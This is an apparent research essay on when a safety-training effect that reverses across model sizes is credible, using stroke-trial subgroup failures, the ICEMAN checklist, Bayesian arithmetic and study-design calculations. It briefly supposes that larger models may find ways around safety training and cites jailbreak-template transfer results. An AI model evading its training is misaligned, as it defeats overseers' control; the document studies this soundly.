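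Stroke research has some of the few trials that followed up a subgroup finding. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five treatments that failed overall but seemed to help one subgroup, and were then tested in a second trial in patients of that type. None of the second trials confirmed the benefit. One, of the drug piracetam, was stopped early for futility and never published. The table shows the other four, with odds ratios for a poor outcome, so values below 1 favour the treatment.

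| Treatment | Promising subgroup | Interaction p | Odds ratio in that subgroup, first trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clomethiazole | Severe stroke | 0.030 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| Surgery for a brain haemorrhage | Blood near the surface | 0.020 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Glyceryl trinitrate | Treated within 6 hours | 0.031 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| Nerinetide | No clot-dissolving drug | 0.033 | 0.85 | No difference (54.6% v 54.3% poor outcomes) |

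In two of the four, the second estimate pointed towards harm, though neither was significant. Glyceryl trinitrate is the most instructive case because it had a plausible mechanism, animal data, a positive pilot trial and a meta-analysis in its favour. But the promising subgroup included only 271 of 4,011 patients and was one of 15 that the researchers examined.

These five pairs are chosen examples, not a systematic sample, and most concern a benefit confined to one group rather than a proven harm in another. A failed follow-up also doesn't prove that there is no effect. For example, when Bath and colleagues combined the patients with superficial haemorrhages from both surgery trials, the odds ratio was 0.78 (p = 0.05). These pairs are therefore a reason to be sceptical of apparent reversals, but we can't use them to estimate how often such reversals are real.

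### Whether model size is different

One can reasonably argue that reversals should be more common across model sizes than across patients. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power* points out that a single patient characteristic matters more when it directly affects how the treatment works, as hormone receptors do for tamoxifen. Model size affects how nearly every kind of training works. A small model may be unable to learn the intended behavior, and a large one may find a way around the training.

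The rarity of reversals in medicine also may not carry over to safety training. *Treating Individuals 2* notes that most treatments carry no substantial risk of harm, so they can only help or have no effect. Safety training has known side effects, such as lost capability and needless refusals, which makes it more like a risky treatment such as surgery.

At least one effect of a training choice clearly changes sign with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) pretrained models on a small collection of specialised text mixed with general web text, and varied the number of passes over the specialised text. They measured each model's loss, in nats, on held-out specialised text. When the specialised text was derived from Wikipedia, going from 24 to 36 passes lowered the loss by 0.064 at 35M parameters but raised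 it by 0.139 at 80M. Both changes are more than 20 standard errors from zero, calculated from the spread between seeds.

But this compares two doses. On medical text from PubMed, the best of the seven tested doses fell from 48 passes at 35M to 8 at 520M. Whenever the best dose changes with model size, some pairs of doses will switch rank. A comparison of safety training with no training would reverse this way only if the fixed dose were so excessive for the large model that no training would be better. A reversal is therefore more plausible when developers copy a recipe from small to large models than when they retune it.

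On the other side, Chen and colleagues tested AI-invented training methods on models up to 4.8 times larger, and the methods kept their gains, although that range is narrow and only a selected few methods were tested. The glyceryl trinitrate trials are a reminder that anyone can supply an explanation like "capability changes the mechanism" after the fact.

If capability causes the reversal, the effect should change with capability even when size stays fixed. Researchers could test this by applying the same safety training to an early and a late checkpoint of one 7B pretraining run. If the effect moves towards harm in the more capable checkpoint, that would support the capability explanation. If it stays the same, something else about the larger models is probably responsible.

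A 5% prior on a reversal seems reasonable for a method tuned at each model size, and perhaps 20% for a recipe copied across a wide range of sizes. These are judgements, not measured rates. For comparison, Bayman and colleagues gave a 16% prior to a reversal between two groups of patients, which falls to 8% if the effect must be at least 10 points in each direction.

### What a positive test is worth

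With a 5% prior, 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the probability that a reversal is real after one positive test is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.040}{0.0875} = 46\%.$$

A positive test multiplies the odds by $0.80/0.05 = 16$. A second, independent positive test multiplies them by 16 again, which brings the probability to 93%. If the second test is negative, the probability falls to 15%.

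| Prior | One positive, 80% power | Two positives, 80% power | One positive, 20% power | Two positives, 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% | 17% | 46% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 50% | 80% |

Two positive results from studies with 20% power provide only as much evidence as one from a study with 80% power. Clinical trials often have even less power to detect subgroup differences. In the simulations in *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine*, trials detected real differences only 6% to 18% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5%. At 10% power, a positive test raises the probability of a real difference from 5% to just under 10%.

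The 5% false-positive rate is the highest that chance alone can produce, and it applies when a method has a strong benefit at one model size and no benefit at the other. If half of the methods without a reversal fit that pattern and the rest have a similar benefit at both sizes, the average false-positive rate is about 2.5%, and the chance that a reversal is real after one positive test is 63%.

Systematic errors work in the opposite direction, and they matter more. Suppose 10% of studies without a true reversal have a flaw that always produces a false one, such as a judge that misreads the trained models' answers at one size. With the original 5% rate of false positives from chance, one positive test leaves only a 23% probability that the reversal is real. Repeating the test with the same judge raises this to only 25%, because the flaw repeats too. A second positive test can raise the probability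 to 93% only if it doesn't share the first test's weaknesses.

### Criteria for a credible reversal

Schandelmaier and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a checklist, ICEMAN, for claims that a treatment works differently in different patients. Users answer five questions about a randomised trial, then place the claim in one of four bands, which correspond roughly to a probability below 25%, 25–50%, 51–75% or above 75% that the difference is real.

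A small p-value is not enough for the highest credibility rating. The manual *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) gives only moderate credibility to a claim from CRASH-2, a trial of tranexamic acid in bleeding trauma patients, that the drug's effect depends on how soon patients receive it. Compared with placebo, the drug multiplied the risk of death from bleeding by 0.68 when patients received it within an hour of injury, by 0.79 at one to three hours, and by 1.44 after that. The interaction had p < 0.0001, and the effect worsened steadily with time. But no earlier trial had shown this pattern, and the protocol named the subgroups without predicting the direction of the difference. The investigators said they had expected early treatment to work better, but the harm after three hours surprised them.

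The first five rows below adapt ICEMAN's questions to model sizes. The sixth was added because ICEMAN gives credit for a rationale stated in advance but does not require a separate test of it.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team predict the direction? | It noticed the pattern afterwards | A dated plan names the size that will show harm |
| Does earlier evidence agree? | None, or it points the other way | Another team found the same reversal in other models |
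| Is chance unlikely? | Reversal test above 0.05 | Reversal test at or below 0.005, counting training runs |
| Did the team test few candidates? | More than 10, uncorrected | Three or fewer, or a correction for all of them |
| Did it avoid arbitrary size groups? | It chose the dividing line from the results | It fixed the sizes or the trend in advance |
| Did it test the mechanism separately? | An explanation added later | Changing the proposed cause at one size shifts the effect as predicted |

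The third row needs the most care because ICEMAN uses the p-value for any difference, which would let a fading benefit count as evidence of a reversal. For the fourth row, the manual gives a cautionary example. Researchers who tested more than 20 patient characteristics reported that surgery to clear a neck artery helped less in patients on low-dose aspirin. A later trial that randomly assigned the dose found the opposite.

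In ICEMAN's scoring, one answer that definitely reduces credibility usually caps the rating at moderate, and two cap it at low. Africa and Mani call the consistency-training reversal exploratory, so it could rate no higher than moderate. Schandelmaier and colleagues admit that the thresholds are arbitrary, and they have too few replications to check the probability bands. The checklist is more useful for finding the weakest part of a claim than for scoring it.

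### A confirmatory study with few large runs

A team that wants to confirm a reversal should first preregister its analysis. It should plan the study around the smallest harm that would matter, not the harm seen in the first study.

Next, the team should train the two arms in pairs from the same base model. If pairing works perfectly and results vary as much as Chang and colleagues found, the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The team then needs about 8 pairs at 70B, instead of 17 unpaired runs per arm, for 80% power to detect a harm of 3 points.

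Estimating the variance from smaller models reduces the evidence needed by more. With only three pairs at 70B and no other variance estimate, the cutoff is 2.92 standard errors, so the average harm must exceed about 5.1 points. If the team instead estimates the variance from ten pairs at 7B and assumes equal variation at 70B, the cutoff falls to 1.83 standard errors, or 3.2 points. Allowing for 1.5 times as much variation at 70B raises the threshold to 4.8 points. The plan should state which assumption the test will use.

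A repeat needs at least fresh seeds, as in Wang and Kanamori's experiment. On a collection of mathematics and code, they found that 8 passes gave a lower loss than 16 at 80M parameters. They chose the same comparison for 520M models and fixed six paired seeds before evaluating any 520M loss. The loss was 0.524 nats lower with 8 passes than with 16 (standard error 0.007). When they repeated the experiment with six new seeds, the difference was 0.509 nats (standard error 0.005). The loss was lower with 8 passes in all twelve pairs. They reported the second result separately and treated the pooled average only as a description.

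This strongly confirms the large-model side, but not the whole reversal. At 50M the result was the opposite, but 16 passes beat 8 by only 0.007 nats on three seeds, and nobody retested this on new seeds. If the standard error was 0.003, as in the corresponding comparison at 80M, the difference is 2.3 standard errors from zero, short of the 2.92 that three pairs require. The Wikipedia comparison is better evidence of a reversal because it is clear on both sides, though it was not repeated on new seeds either.

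At 520M, the study's effect was nearly 30 times the standard deviation between pairs, so a single pair would almost have been enough. Safety researchers will rarely have this advantage, because rates of unwanted behaviour are much noisier.

Fresh seeds leave everything else the same, including the judge, the prompts and the base model, so a second model family tests for more possible errors. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was still the most effective on the other in 67% of pairs that differed in safety-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed. This is a reason to value a new base model over another safety-training seed.

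One affordable design would use two families, each with ten pairs at 7B and four at 70B. This requires training 56 models, 16 of them at 70B. If pairs vary by 3 points at both sizes and the team includes the 7B pairs in a pooled variance estimate, the test in each family has an 80% chance of detecting a harm of about 3.9 points at 70B. If both families have a harm of that size at 70B and a clear benefit at 7B, the team will detect the reversal in both about 64% of the time.

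If the harm at 70B is the more doubtful of the two effects, the team should train the 70B pairs first. If those pairs show a benefit, the team can stop early, because giving up on a claim never adds false positives. Stopping early to declare a reversal does add them, unless the plan includes a correction for it.

### Acting before the question is settled

A developer deciding whether to use a method on a 70B model only needs to know whether it harms 70B models, while a researcher who wants to establish a reversal also needs to know its effect at 7B. For the developer, results at 7B matter only as evidence about 70B. Harm at 70B is at least as likely as a reversal towards harm, since the method might harm both sizes.

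The next table gives invented losses for three options, in arbitrary units. It assumes for now that a test would reveal the truth.

| Option | Loss if the method harms 70B models | Loss if it helps | Expected loss at a 15% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with the method now | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Delay and test first | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Drop the method | 0 | 30 | 25.5 |

If the chance of harm is 15%, the method probably helps, and the evidence is too weak to establish a reversal. Waiting is still the best choice, because a short delay does little harm compared with deploying a model that the training has made worse. Dropping the method is the worst choice, because it would probably mean losing a benefit.

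A realistic test makes mistakes. Suppose it detects harm 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and the developer drops the method only after a positive result. The expected loss from delaying is then 9.3, still below 15. With these losses, delaying is the best option when the probability of harm is between about 8% and 48%. Going ahead is better below that range, and dropping the method without testing it is better above it.

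ICEMAN advises doctors to use the overall result for every subgroup when a claimed subgroup difference is more likely false than true. That is sensible for a doctor who has to treat a patient today and cannot run another trial first. A developer can often run another test before deploying, and whether to wait for it depends on how long it takes and how much damage a worse model would do. If the method protects against a danger that is already present, a month's delay might do 20 units of damage instead of 5, and at a 15% chance that the method is harmful, the developer should deploy with it and test it afterwards.
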